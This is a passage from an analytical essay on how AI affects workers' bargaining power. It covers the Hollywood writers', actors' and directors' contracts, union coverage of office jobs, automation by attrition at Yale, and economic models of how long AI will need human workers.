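The writers' strike lasted 148 days, according to DLA Piper (2023), and the actors' strike lasted 118. They overlapped for 75 days, so together they disrupted the industry for 191. According to the law firm McGuireWoods, the writers wanted AI not to write or rewrite scripts, studios not to treat its output as source material, and nobody to train it on members' work. The writers got most of this, but not the ban on training.

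Studios pay less for rewriting a script than for writing a new one, so a studio could have generated a rough draft with AI and hired a writer to fix it at the lower rate. *What the 2023 Hollywood Writers’ Agreement Says About the Use of AI* (2023) reproduces the clause that prevents this. A studio that gives a writer an AI draft must disclose where it came from and pay at least the full minimum for an original screenplay. The writer also gets credit as the first writer. The law firm Perkins Coie points out that this credit affects residuals, the payments people receive when a film or programme is reused.

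Suppose a studio pays $100,000 for a new screenplay and $40,000 for a rewrite. An AI draft that still needs a writer would save the studio $60,000 without the clause and nothing with it, however cheap the AI is. But if the draft were good enough to film without a rewrite, the studio could hire nobody and save the whole $100,000.

The writers' contract contains no explicit rule against filming an AI script, although the guild's summary, "AI can't write or rewrite literary material", sounds like a ban. The contract only defines AI output as something other than literary material. The guild could still argue that a studio filming an AI script had broken its promise not to exploit AI material to evade the clause. Writers are therefore well protected as long as studios need somebody to finish the script, but much less protected once studios no longer do.

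Television writers have a second protection that doesn't mention AI. Many series must employ a minimum number of writers, including two besides the showrunner during production. Like the rule that large airliners need two pilots, this requires people whether or not a machine could do the work. The 2026 contract extended the production rule to more streaming and pay-television series.

Under the 2023 terms, a writer also needs the studio's consent to use AI, and the studio cannot require a writer to use a program that produces script material. It can still require other software, such as a plagiarism checker.

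The 2023 contract did not explicitly forbid studios to train AI on scripts, LAist reported, but the guild reserved the right to argue that existing rules already forbade it. Studios also agreed to meet the guild at least twice a year, on request, to discuss how they used AI. By 2025 the guild had held such meetings with every major studio, according to its magazine, Written By.

Directors had settled before the other two unions in 2023. Their agreement prevents studios from delegating members' work to generative AI.

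### Copies of real actors

A digital replica is an AI-made copy of a real performer's voice or likeness. The actors' 2023 contract generally required studios to get the performer's consent before using one, but it had gaps. The Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026) describes several that the next contract closed:

| Use of a replica | 2023 contract | 2026 contract |
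|---|---|---|
| A replica the studio did not make, such as one the actor already had | Consent required, pay open to negotiation | Consent required, with at least a day performer's minimum pay and, where a human performance would earn them, residuals |
| Dubbing an actor into another language | No consent needed | Consent needed for productions that begin filming from July 2027 |
| Altering a recorded performance | No consent needed if the change fits what was "scripted" | Only a script the actor had received by the last day of performing the scene counts |
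| A replica made from ordinary footage, without a scan | Not explicitly covered | Same protection as a replica made from a scan |

The right to refuse a replica is worth most to an actor whom the studio particularly wants. A star can name a price or turn the offer down, but an unknown actor who refuses may lose the part to somebody who agrees. The new minimum pay helps by limiting how far actors can undercut each other. It does nothing for actors who lose work because a studio uses a replica of somebody else.

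Replicas could also weaken a strike by allowing studios to keep producing scenes without the actors. Under the 2026 contract, a studio cannot use an actor's replica during a strike if that use requires the actor's consent and the actor could refuse to work. This limits what studios can earn during a strike (their disagreement income), so it may be worth more to actors as a group than a somewhat higher fee. But actors can usually strike only after their contract has expired, so the clause is useful only if it still binds the studios then. It also does not cover synthetic performers, which AI generates without copying any particular person.

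Video game performers had already won a similar protection. They went on strike over AI in July 2024, for about eleven months, and ratified a new agreement in July 2025. The AI terms were the notable change in that agreement, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *Inside the New SAG-AFTRA Interactive Media Agreement*. Studios need performers' consent to use replicas, and performers can suspend that consent during a strike.

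### A price for synthetic performers

The actors' 2025 contract for commercials, which they won without a strike, requires advertisers to pay for using synthetic performers. DLA Piper (2025) reports that an advertiser who uses one owes one and a half times the session fee, which is what a performer gets for a recording session, plus benefit contributions. A separate rule covers commercials that have only synthetic performers. An advertiser that generates a performance from a real person's replica needs the person's informed consent and owes the same one and a half session fees, along with the usual payments for running the commercial.

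If a human performer's session fee is $1,000, a synthetic performer costs $1,500 plus the cost of generating it, leaving aside benefits and later payments for reuse. Even if generation were free, the advertiser would pay $500 more for the session. SAG-AFTRA therefore has good grounds for saying that the contract removes the economic advantage of synthetic performers, at least for advertisers who have signed it.

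The union was expected to ask for something similar in film and television. TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA’s New AI Protections* describes the idea, known as the "Tilly tax" after Tilly Norwood, a much-publicised AI-generated actress. A studio that cast a synthetic performer would pay into a compensation fund the amount a union member would have earned for the role. Two studio sources told TheWrap that the AMPTP would not consider it, because studios' use of synthetic performers was still hypothetical.

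If studios expected to make little use of synthetic performers, the payment would have cost them little. Their refusal suggests they wanted to keep the option cheap, or feared that the first price would be hard to lower later. It is reasonable to avoid fixing a price for something nobody has tried, but West Coast dock employers accepted a comparable risk in 1960, when they agreed to pay for machines that mostly had not arrived.

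### Proving "significant additional value"

Under the actors' 2023 contract, a studio that wanted to use a synthetic performer had to notify the union and bargain. In the 2026 contract, studios also declare that they do not intend to use one in a role a person would otherwise play unless it brings "significant additional value" to the production. They have to show this value compared with both an actor in person and a digital replica. If a studio breaks these commitments, the union can take it to arbitration and seek damages greater than the wages a person would have earned.

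The contract does not define "significant additional value". According to RedShark News, critics in the union consider the phrase too vague to enforce and expect studios to test its limits. The union's chief negotiator, Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, argues that the uncertainty will deter studios. He expects bargaining and arbitration to take about a month, which could disrupt a production that has already booked its crew and stages.

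Suppose a role would cost $100,000 with a person and $10,000 with a synthetic performer. A Tilly tax of $100,000 would have raised the cost of the synthetic performer to $110,000, so the studio would have used one only for something a person could not do as well. Under the terms the union accepted, a studio without a good justification has to weigh the $90,000 it would save against the damages it might owe. If the damages would be $100,000, using the synthetic performer still saves money on average unless the chance of having to pay them is above 90 percent. If the damages would be $300,000, that threshold falls to 30 percent.

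Delay and legal costs would make the gamble less attractive, particularly for small roles. But a studio could limit the delay by starting the process early, and lower the legal cost per role by bargaining over several roles at once.

Comparing synthetic performers with replicas strengthens the union's position more than the critics acknowledge. Crabtree-Ireland says that the two can do almost the same things, and that the main difference is that an actor has to consent to a replica and be paid for it. If a studio needs an AI performance because a stunt is too dangerous, it will have to explain why a replica would not do. By using a synthetic performer instead, the studio mainly avoids having to get an actor's consent and pay a fee.

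The most important unsettled question is whether saving money counts as value. If an arbitrator decided that it did, perhaps because the savings would pay for better sets or more scenes, studios could justify a synthetic performer in almost any role. If savings don't count, the test could protect actors well even from very cheap AI, though not from AI that audiences preferred.

It is hard to tell how much the clauses have restrained studios so far. Studios could still call synthetic performers hypothetical in 2026, perhaps because the 2023 terms deterred them, but inadequate technology or worries about copyright would explain this equally well. The writers' contract lets studios refuse any use of AI that might endanger the copyright in a script, so they have their own reason to be careful. The number of writing jobs has fallen, but the guild describes this as a contraction of the whole industry,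 so it doesn't show that AI took the jobs or that the clauses failed. A better test would compare similar productions inside and outside the union contracts.

### Notice without payment

The writers kept all their 2023 terms and gained a right to be told about some AI licences. The contract text published by WGA (2026) requires a studio to tell the guild in writing if it licenses scripts to train AI. The guild can then ask for a meeting to discuss the licence, including "remuneration, if any", but the studio does not have to pay the writers anything.

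The duty is also narrow, applying only if an unaffiliated company compensates the studio and the AI system is commercially available to the public and will produce new material. A studio that trained its own private system on its scripts would owe no notice under this paragraph, though the guild could still ask about it at one of its regular meetings. Actors won almost identical terms for their recorded performances, and studios must also notify directors when licensing the directors' work for training.

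The studios refused to share licensing revenue for the same reason they refused the Tilly tax. TheWrap's *DGA Unveils New Labor Contract Details* reports their argument that they had not yet found a way to earn steady income from AI licences. They had some evidence for this, because Disney's planned partnership with OpenAI had collapsed earlier in the year when OpenAI shut down its video software, Sora. But this objection does not explain why writers could not get a percentage of any future licensing revenue, since the studios would owe them nothing unless the licences earned money.

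In October 2026, the unions also filed court arguments supporting *The New York Times* in its case against Microsoft and OpenAI, according to WGA's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). A ruling that AI companies need permission to train on copyrighted work would make licences more valuable. In film and television, though, the licence fees might go to the studios that own the copyright, and writers would still have to bargain for a share.

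Directors won control over AI-generated footage in their productions and the right to be told, while negotiating a job, how the studio plans to use AI. Employers will also pay for a training programme for directors that includes AI skills. The training could help directors who are still in demand, but it will not create work for those studios no longer hire.

### Why was there more money for health than for AI?

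All three unions gave the studios a longer contract than the usual three years:

| | Writers | Actors | Directors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of contract | Four years, to 1 May 2030 | Four years, to 30 June 2030 | Four years |
| Votes in favour | 90.38% | 91.42% | "Overwhelming", no figure given |
| Rises in most minimum pay | 1.5%, then 3% a year | 3% a year | Increases agreed |
| Studios' health contributions, as a share of pay | From 13% to 16.75% | 1 percentage point more | From 11.25% to 14% |

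Actors' pensions will also get an additional 1 percent of pay as two older plans merge into one. The high votes in favour are better evidence that writers and actors would accept the contracts than that they were enthusiastic about them. Only about 19 percent of eligible actors voted (Dalton, 2026, *Actors’ union approves 4-year contract with studios and streamers*).

The writers' health fund was close to running out of money. The WGA's summary of the deal attributes this to fewer jobs, which had cut contributions, and to medical costs that had been rising by 13 percent a year since 2019. The contract will bring the fund an estimated $321 million over four years. Of that, $280 million is new money from the studios, or about $70 million a year, compared with $22 million a year when the guild last sought more for the fund, in 2017. Members could see what they would lose without this money,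 whereas a fee for synthetic performers or AI licences would have paid them nothing until studios began using either.

The studios had reason to pay because they wanted to avoid another long stoppage. SAG-AFTRA's *More AI Protections. Enhanced Scale Compensation. A Path to One Pension* (2026) reports that the studios proposed the fourth year for stability, and that the union accepted only after the studios had made it worthwhile. The studios could estimate the cost of higher health contributions fairly well, but a price for AI would have been open-ended and would have restricted them more as the technology improved.

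The 2023 strikes probably also weakened the unions' threat to strike again. Members had lost months of income and had fewer jobs to return to. Studios that make fewer programmes lose less in each week of a strike. Actors' minimum pay rose by 7 percent in the first year of the 2023 contract and by 3 percent in the first year of this one, which is consistent with weaker leverage. But high inflation had pushed up wage demands before 2023, so strikes and job losses may not explain the whole difference.

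Better AI could have helped or hurt the unions in the talks, because it gave members a stronger reason to demand protection but also made the freedom to use AI more valuable to studios. Studios could not yet make their usual films without actors, so AI probably influenced the deal more through what both sides expected it to do later than through what studios could do with it during a strike.

The writers also paid for part of the rescue. Their first-year pay rise was half the actors', and their insurance premiums will go up from 2027. The most a writer can owe each year for in-network treatment under the main plan will rise from $1,000 to $2,500. Writers with irregular work lose the most, because from July 2027 a writer will have to earn $53,773 a year to qualify for insurance. Under the old rule the threshold would have been about $48,900, so the change will deny coverage to a writer earning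 $50,000.

Writers can also collect points in good years that keep them insured between jobs. A writer earning $100,000 a year used to get one point but will now get none, because the first point will require $200,000. Staying on the main plan will also use up more points than before. As with the coal miners' pensions, the rescue protects people with steady work better than those who are losing it. The guild could hardly have kept the old rules, though, since a writer had to earn nearly $190,000 a year to cover the average cost of insurance.

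### If AI became much cheaper than people

Some of the AI clauses forbid a use of AI, some require the studio to pay for it, some require a person's consent, and the rest only require the studio to discuss it.

| Clause | Type | If AI became much cheaper than people |
|---|---|---|
| Directors' work must be done by a person | Ban | Holds while the contract lasts, but one person might supervise far more work |
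| Studios cannot require writers to use AI to write | Consent right | Holds for writers whom studios still hire |
| Full screenplay pay for rewriting an AI draft | Price | Holds until a draft no longer needs a writer |
| One and a half session fees for a synthetic performer in a commercial | Price | Holds, because the fee does not fall with the cost of AI |
| Consent and minimum pay for digital replicas | Consent right and price | Holds for the person copied, but not for other actors |
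| "Significant additional value" for synthetic performers | Conditional ban, with a duty to bargain | Depends on whether arbitrators count savings as value |
| Notice of licences for AI training | Duty to talk | Does not make AI use more expensive |

Of these protections, the fee in commercials is the least weakened by falling AI costs. In the example of the $100,000 role, a synthetic performer costs $10,000, so using one saves the studio $90,000, and would save $100,000 if it were free. A fee equal to the human wage would cancel the saving in either case. But companies outside the contract do not have to pay the fee, and the cheaper AI becomes, the more an advertiser would gain by working with one of them.

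The Tilly tax would also have protected the health and pension funds by bringing in some money for roles that no person played. The studios' contributions to these funds are a percentage of members' wages, unlike the coal owners' royalty on each ton. If AI replaced half of the paid work and wages otherwise stayed the same, contributions would fall by about half, even if the studios released just as many films.

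All of these clauses expire with the contracts. The writers' and actors' contracts end within two months of each other in 2030, so the two unions could strike at the same time, as they did in 2023. That would be a serious threat if studios still needed either group to produce work that audiences would pay for. If AI could replace both, the studios would have little reason to renew a ban or a fee, and the unions, by agreeing to a fourth year, would have given up a chance to renegotiate in 2029.

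## What power do non-union and already displaced workers have?

Writers and actors could bargain over AI because their unions already had contracts with the large studios. Most office workers whose tasks AI can do have no union and no contract to put a clause in. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counts workers as covered if they belong to a union or if a union contract applies to their job. Its figures for the United States in 2025 show how little coverage there is in the jobs and industries where people mostly work with text, numbers and code:

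| Group | Employees | Covered by a union |
|---|---|---|
| Office and administrative support jobs | 15.8 million | 9.9% |
| Computer and mathematical jobs | 6.5 million | 4.4% |
| Professional and technical services | 11.9 million | 2.0% |
| Insurance | 2.7 million | 1.8% |
| Finance | 4.7 million | 1.1% |
| Everyone aged 16 to 24 | 19.3 million | 5.6% |
| All employees | 146.7 million | 11.2% |

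Workers with a scarce skill can have bargaining power and earn a lot without a union. In computer and mathematical jobs, full-time workers outside unions had median earnings of $2,045 a week, compared with $1,665 for union members. This doesn't show that unions lower pay, because the two groups work for different kinds of employer. But if AI makes a skill common, workers without a union have no contract to slow the fall in their pay.

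Unions cover more of the workforce in much of Europe, but few of those surveyed had reached an agreement on AI. Eurofound's *Collective bargaining on artificial intelligence at work* cites a survey in which 20 percent of service-sector unions reported an agreement that dealt with AI. According to WageIndicator's *Collective bargaining practices on AI and algorithmic management in European services sectors*, that figure is based on 90 answers, so about 18 unions reported one. The 20 percent is a share of unions, and the share of agreements that mention AI could be much lower.

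It is also out of date, because the survey took place in 2023. UNI Europa's *New studies show 42 per cent of trade unions are already negotiating* (2024) announced the results the following March. WageIndicator's *Shaping the Future of Work* (2026) reports many newer agreements in Spain, where a national framework requires new contracts to cover AI or digital technology, and in Italy. But the unions' usual priorities were privacy, data protection and the right to challenge automated decisions, none of which protects jobs.

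### Bargaining alone

Suppose ten clerks produce 1,000 a week, and each would have 40 a week without an agreement. If one leaves, the other nine can cover some of the work and produce 920. Each clerk therefore adds 80, and a clerk who bargains alone gets a wage of 60 if the surplus is split equally. If all ten bargain together, and the office can produce nothing without them, each gets 70, as in the baseline example.

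Now the employer buys an AI tool that produces nothing by itself but lets nine clerks produce 950. The office has only enough business for 1,000, so the tool adds nothing when all ten are at work. The wage of a clerk who bargains alone falls from 60 to 45, because losing one clerk now costs the employer only 50. The ten could still get 70 each by bargaining together.

Estlund treats automation as one of several ways employers can do without their own employees, along with outsourcing the work, moving it abroad or giving it to independent contractors. Each option lowers workers' bargaining power even if the employer never uses it. Workers can also benefit from an option they never use, because some non-union firms pay well to discourage them from organising. Few employers in finance can be very worried about organising, since unions cover about one worker in ninety there.

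Estlund offers this as an untested hypothesis, but there is evidence that AI can make workers easier to replace with other people. Marciniak (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation*, describes Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond's study of 5,172 customer-support agents. An AI assistant raised the number of problems the agents solved per hour by 15 percent on average. Inexperienced agents improved most, while the best became only slightly faster and sometimes did slightly worse work. If a newcomer with the software is nearly as good as a veteran, the employer loses less when the veteran leaves, and an outside contractor can more easily take over the work.

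Freelancers are in an even weaker position, because their clients can stop using them without dismissing anyone. Marciniak also cites research by Hui, Reshef and Zhou, who found that freelancers in highly exposed occupations lost both work and earnings after the release of ChatGPT and two image generators. A strong record did not protect them, and some of the best freelancers may have lost more than others. Freelancers who are independent contractors have no right under US labour law to bargain collectively with their clients.

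### What must an employer discuss?

US law does not require employers to bargain over automation with workers who have no union. If workers have a union, their employer must bargain over pay, hours and working conditions, but the courts have exempted some business decisions. In *Fibreboard* (1964), the Supreme Court ruled that a company had to bargain before replacing its maintenance workers with a contractor's employees. In *First National Maintenance* (1981), it ruled that a company could close part of its business for economic reasons without bargaining over the decision, but still had to bargain over the effects, such as severance pay.

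Replacing workers with software resembles both cases in some ways, so whether an employer has to bargain over the decision itself may depend on the details. A union can more safely count on bargaining over the effects. Either way, the employer only has to bargain in good faith, and if talks deadlock, it can generally go ahead.

A union may also accept less than the law would otherwise give it. Harvard University (2026) has published a bargaining text that would let the university use AI "in its sole discretion". The union could raise concerns in a committee, and Harvard would bargain over the effects only as far as federal law required.

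Non-union workers have a right to strike. In 1962 the Supreme Court sided with seven non-union workers who had walked out of a bitterly cold machine shop in Baltimore. Clerks could also walk out over working conditions, but they would have no strike fund, and in an economic strike their employer could permanently replace them.

In much of Europe, workers can also have a say through a works council, a body that employees elect to represent everyone at a workplace, whether or not they belong to a union. EU law requires larger employers to inform and consult employees' representatives about decisions likely to change the organisation of work substantially. German councils have stronger rights:

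- They can bring in an expert to assess AI at the employer's expense.
- The employer needs their agreement, or a ruling from a conciliation board, to introduce technology that can monitor staff.
- If the employer plans large-scale dismissals, they can usually force it to accept a social plan that compensates the people affected.

The right over monitoring may be the most useful of these, because much office software records what its users do. A council could offer to agree quickly to such software in exchange for training or job guarantees. But it cannot block a machine simply because it saves labour, and it cannot call a strike.

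Multinational companies may also have a European works council, which represents employees across countries. Companies with at least 1,000 employees in the participating countries, including at least 150 in each of two countries, must negotiate one if enough employees ask. The council has a right to be informed and consulted on matters that affect more than one country, but it has no veto.

### Automation without dismissals

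These rights are most useful when an employer announces a plan or dismisses people. They are less useful when an employer automates by attrition, which means not replacing people who leave. If the clerks' employer pays a fixed 60 a week, the tenth clerk costs 10 a week more than they add once the AI tool arrives. Without dismissing anyone, the employer can leave the job empty the next time a clerk retires or resigns.

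Not replacing workers who leave can shrink a workforce quickly. If a 100-person office loses 10 percent of its staff each year and replaces nobody, 59 people remain after five years. US law requires large employers to give 60 days' notice of a mass layoff, but retirements and voluntary resignations don't count as layoffs. A German social plan compensates employees for what they lose, so it doesn't cover people the company never hired.

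Attrition also gives workers no obvious moment to strike. Few people would give up a week's pay over one unfilled job, and by the time many jobs have gone unfilled, many of the workers who might have objected have left. The remaining workers may become harder to spare, since losing another person is more disruptive when an office is already short-staffed. But this helps them only if the software does not improve fast enough to cover their work too.

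*Artificial University*, a report by Local 34-UNITE HERE, the union of Yale University's clerical and technical workers, describes what it calls "passive automation" at Yale. The union published the report during contract talks, so it had an interest in showing that AI threatened its members. Of the 2,455 members who answered a survey in March 2025, 719 (29 percent) said their department used AI or automation.

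Tamera Sternberger used to spend weeks drafting and revising appeals to donors. Her managers now produce them with Clarity, Yale's own AI platform, and she organises event logistics, including moving equipment. In *Yale clerical workers say automation is eroding their jobs*, Deminne (2026) quotes her as saying that writing and editing had been at least half of her job. Like the inventory clerks in Autor and Thompson's study, she kept the part of her job that more people could do.

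The union had 4,112 members in April 2025, according to Deminne, and 3,933 by the time of the report, a drop of 4.4 percent. The timing fits the union's explanation, because Yale released Clarity in late 2024 and then encouraged staff to use it. But it fits budget cuts equally well. Yale Alumni Magazine's *Campus Clips* reports that the university paused hiring for 90 days in summer 2025 and was cutting its budget because of a higher federal tax on its endowment income. University leaders said they hoped to make most staff reductions through attrition.

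Yale might therefore have left many of these jobs empty even without AI, though AI could have made it easier to manage without them. The membership total alone cannot show how many jobs were lost to AI. Researchers could separate the effects of AI from those of budget cuts by comparing departments that faced similar cuts but used AI to different degrees.

Yale's 2022 union contract shows how little a right to notice may achieve. It commits Yale only to "endeavor" to give 90 days' notice before introducing technology that could substantially change members' work. The union has filed a grievance saying that Yale failed to give the required notice, while Yale says that using AI is voluntary. Yale must negotiate over the technology's effects if the union asks, but it can introduce the technology even if they don't agree. An arbitrator can then rule on the effects and the remedy, but not on the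 decision to introduce the technology.

The same contract protects clerks well against layoffs. They get 90 days' notice, help finding another job at Yale and, if that fails, a place in a pool of staff who do temporary work while they keep looking. This protection gives Yale another reason to wait for people to leave, since an employee who resigns isn't entitled to it.

Local 34 can raise the issue of unfilled jobs when its contract comes up for renewal. In October 2026 it rallied with two other Yale unions under the slogan "We Can't Keep Up". The three unions have about 9,000 members in total. Non-union clerks have no contract renewal to organise around, and no membership records they could use to count how many colleagues have gone.

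### The people whom employers do not hire

If employers mainly automate by attrition, the damage should show up first among people looking for a first job. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...*, found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most AI-exposed US jobs was 19 percent below that of their peers. First-time job seekers have very little bargaining power because they have no job to walk out of and few unions would count them as members.

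Evidence from other countries is mixed. The Banque de France's *Generative AI* (2026) reports that permanent hiring of young people has fallen more in AI-exposed occupations than in others since late 2022, but that total headcount has not discernibly fallen. If so, French employers must be hiring other people, using more temporary contracts, or losing fewer existing staff. That would still be bad for graduates who want permanent jobs, but it differs from the shrinking workforce that Yale's union describes.

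*StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (Head Topics, 2026) reports that Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring. Youth hiring in Canada also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI, which suggests that something else caused at least part of the decline. A general slump could also hit the young hardest in the United States, so it would be premature to attribute the whole 19 percent gap to AI. But a study that looked only for layoffs would miss young people who were never hired, just as a count of dismissed dockers would have missed everyone the ports stopped hiring.

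### Know-how, data and resignations

Employers often need their staff's help to make AI work. *Workers actually have significant leverage on AI right now* (2026), by the TUC, the federation of British unions, points out that only about one in six UK firms was adopting AI. Workers know which parts of a job go wrong and why, while managers often don't. Many also use AI secretly because they expect more work if their employer finds out how much time it saves.

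The TUC's best example is Ford, which rehired veteran engineers after its AI systems failed. An executive admitted that the company had paid too little attention to their experience. People who have left a firm can therefore regain some leverage if they took essential knowledge with them. The example shows that Ford needed the engineers, but the TUC does not report their terms, so we can't tell whether they were able to negotiate higher pay.

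Workers will find it hard to bargain with the same know-how more than once. After a clerk explains how to handle the awkward cases, the employer can write the explanation into the software's instructions and no longer needs the clerk for it. Colleagues can also undercut each other, because if one of ten clerks explains the job, the other nine gain little by refusing to. Local 34-UNITE HERE says a manager in Yale's fundraising office encouraged a worker to tell a group preparing guidance on AI how the worker had automated parts of their own job. Yale apparently asked for this knowledge as an ordinary part of the work.

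Vincent (2025), in *On AI-driven Job Apocalypses and Collective Bargaining for Information*, argues that AI developers use records of human work as training data to reproduce the tasks workers are paid to do. The people who produce those records could therefore bargain over them together. Vincent also expects AI to progress more slowly where data is scarce, including the data needed to check whether a system works well enough to use.

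Bargaining over data requires many people to act together. If a company needs records from any 600 of 1,000 translators, up to 400 can refuse without leaving it short. If more refuse, the company may still be able to buy similar records from a translation agency.

Employees have less leverage here than freelancers because the employer usually owns what they produce at work. Displaced workers have even less, because they cannot take back records that a company has already used, and their old employer may hold years of them. I think data gives leverage mainly to people who still produce something new that developers need, such as specialists who test systems in their own field, and most displaced clerks do not produce anything like that.

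The simplest threat a worker without a union can make is to resign, and it works when other employers are short of staff. Estlund notes that even less-skilled workers had meaningful bargaining power late in the Covid pandemic. But an employer that wants a smaller workforce may welcome a resignation. In the example of the ten clerks, the employer saves 10 a week when the first one leaves. If many employers adopt the same software, the clerk will also have fewer jobs to move to.

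### Votes and joining a union

Displaced workers and people no employer has hired can still vote. The TUC cites figures showing that seven in ten people in Britain worry about AI's economic effects, and that 65 percent expect large firms and investors to capture most of the gains. It argues that governments and AI companies therefore need to offer workers something to avoid a backlash. Voting is a plausible source of power, particularly for people who have no work to withhold from an employer. But the TUC is trying to persuade workers to act, and people who worry about AI won't necessarily vote for a particular policy.

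The data-centre votes of November 2026 show that public anger can be effective without protecting jobs. *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (Political Wire, 2026) reported CNBC's count of 41 local measures in 10 US states, nearly all of which went against the industry. Opponents were concerned about utility bills, water use and air pollution (*Revolting Against Data Centers*, Capital B, 2026). If a town blocks a data centre over its water supply, a local insurance office can still run the same AI from a data centre in another state.

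In three survey experiments reported in *No Rage Against the Machines*, Zhang (2019) told American workers about the effects of automation on jobs. The information convinced them that automation threatened American jobs, but it did not change their views on welfare, immigration or trade. This suggests that awareness of the risk will not lead to political demands by itself. However, the experiments predate ChatGPT, and reading about automation is very different from losing a job to it.

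Golin and Rauh (2022) found in *The Impact of Fear of Automation* that US workers who are more afraid of automation are also more interested in joining a union. That interest is much harder to act on, because workers usually need majority support before their employer has to bargain with them. Estlund notes that employers often respond to organising campaigns by stressing that they can permanently replace strikers. Better AI could make that warning more convincing, so the workers with the most reason to want a union may be the most afraid to vote for one.

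## How long will AI need people to work alongside it?

In the four-task job described earlier, automating three of the tasks raised the wage for the last one from 70 to 220 a week. The extra 150 a week adds up to 15,600 over two years and 156,000 over twenty. How long an employer needs workers can therefore matter more to those workers than how badly it needs them today. Nobody can predict with much confidence when partial automation will end, but there are economic reasons why it could last, and there are some measurements of how quickly AI is taking over the remaining work.

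### When the last few percent cost too much

AI systems become more accurate with more data, larger models and longer training, but each improvement costs more than the one before. Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026), in *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*, modelled how this affects an employer's choice. They applied the model to computer vision, software that recognises what is in an image. In a task such as inspecting parts, the software could do the visual work, but people would still have to do the rest. The employer's total cost is:

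cost = wages × (1 − d × r) + cost of the AI

Using the AI saves an employer wages × d × r, where wages are what the task costs if people do all of it, d is the share of the work that is visual, and r is the share of the visual work that the AI takes over. The AI is worth having if it costs less than this saving. The employer should then pay for more accuracy until the next improvement would cost more than the wages it saves.

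Suppose a large firm pays $100,000 a year for a task that is 80 percent visual, and a small firm pays $10,000 for the same kind of work. The AI costs nothing to run once built. In the last column, twenty large firms share one system.

| Share of visual work the AI does | Yearly cost of the AI | Total cost, small firm | Total cost, large firm | Total cost per firm if twenty share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
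| None | $0 | $10,000 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| 50% | $10,000 | $16,000 | $70,000 | $60,500 |
| 80% | $20,000 | $23,600 | $56,000 | $37,000 |
| 95% | $35,000 | $37,400 | $59,000 | $25,750 |
| 100% | $70,000 | $72,000 | $90,000 | $23,500 |

These examples show all three of the model's possible outcomes. No automation is best for the small firm, partial automation for the large firm, and full automation for the twenty firms that share the cost. Going from 95 to 100 percent would cost the large firm $35,000 and save it only $4,000 in wages, but each of the twenty firms would pay $1,750 for the same improvement. Even with full automation, people do the $20,000 of work that isn't visual.

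Li and colleagues measure the AI's share of the work by how much uncertainty it removes. Suppose a zoologist has to identify an animal that could equally well belong to any of 256 species, and software narrows the choice to four. By this measure, the software has done three quarters of the work, because narrowing 256 species to one takes eight halvings and narrowing them to four takes six. Psychologists have found that people take longer to choose when they face more uncertainty, which supports using this measure for quick decisions. But the last four species may look almost identical, and telling them apart could take the zoologist most of the time, in which case the measure overstates how much labour the software saves.

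To estimate how much visual work AI would take over in the US economy, Li and colleagues surveyed 3,778 people about 461 visual tasks and analysed 420 of them. If every firm had to build its own system, AI would profitably take over 10.8 percent of the visual work in these tasks, measured by pay, with 8.4 percent through partial automation and 2.4 percent through full automation. If one system served the whole economy, the total would rise to 99.6 percent, with 95.8 percent through full automation.

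Li and colleagues conclude that partial automation is often the long-run outcome rather than a stage on the way to full automation. Their estimates support this only where firms can't share AI systems. Sharing within narrow industries raises the automated share to 96.7 percent, and companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic already sell the same general models to everyone. The figure for economy-wide sharing is an upper limit because it assumes one system would suit every firm. Even at that limit, the automated work would account for less than 4 percent of all US pay, because most work isn't visual. The estimates also hold wages and computing costs fixed, so they don't show how many years the partial stage would last.

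### Why AI can take over several steps at once

The computer vision model treats each task separately. In *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026) study work done in a series of steps. Their example is a data scientist who chooses a business question, fetches data, analyses it, drafts a report and presents it. AI can do the middle three steps as a chain, using the result of each in the next, while the data scientist checks only the draft. Adding a step to the chain saves a separate check but makes the chain more likely to fail.

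Suppose a report needs an hour's work from each of three specialists. AI could do any of the steps, but a person would need 30 minutes to instruct it and check the result, whether it had done one step or all three. If the result is wrong, the AI starts again. The table gives the average minutes of human work per report:

| AI's success rate on each step | People do everything | A check after each step | One check at the end |
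|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 180 | 180 | 240 |
| 60% | 180 | 150 | 139 |
| 80% | 180 | 113 | 59 |
| 95% | 180 | 95 | 35 |

The firm gains nothing from an AI that succeeds half the time. If the AI is slightly better than that, the firm does best by having each specialist check one step. Once the success rate passes about 58 percent, a single check at the end takes less time, so the firm needs only one of the three specialists. Total human work barely changes at that point, staying at about 156 minutes per report, but one person now does all of it.

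Gans and Goldfarb's model also had sudden jumps in automation, caused by the cost of the machines. In this model, the jumps come from dropping checks. A specialist can lose a step to AI despite being better at it, because keeping a person in the middle would require another check. A job therefore isn't necessarily safe just because AI has improved for several years without changing it.

Demirer and colleagues found signs of chaining in data on how people use Anthropic's models. The steps AI carried out tended to be next to each other. AI also did less in occupations where the steps that suited it were scattered, as in tutoring, where preparation alternates with responding to the student. When similar steps appeared in different occupations, AI was more likely to do them where it also did the neighbouring steps. This is reasonable support for the theory, though the order of the steps in each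 occupation came from a GPT model and may be wrong in places.

### What the latest figures measure

The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on freelance projects that clients had paid professionals to do, and measures how often evaluators judge the agent's work at least as good as the professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* (2025), the best agent succeeded on 2.5 percent of projects. Thirteen months later, in November 2026, the best score was 41.3 percent, which Anthropic reported for its own model in the announcement *Claude Fable 5.2*. The other models listed in the announcement scored between 17.9 and 21.3 percent.

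A success rate of 41.3 percent would save less than 41 percent of the human work, because clients don't know in advance which results will be good and somebody has to check them all. Suppose checking takes a tenth of the time a person would need for the project, and a freelancer redoes every failure from scratch. At a success rate of 2.5 percent, using AI would increase human work by 7.5 percent. At 41.3 percent it would reduce it by 31 percent, and at 90 percent by 80 percent. The index covers only work that clients can hand to an outsider over the internet, so it is a poor guide to jobs that depend on knowing a firm and its customers well.

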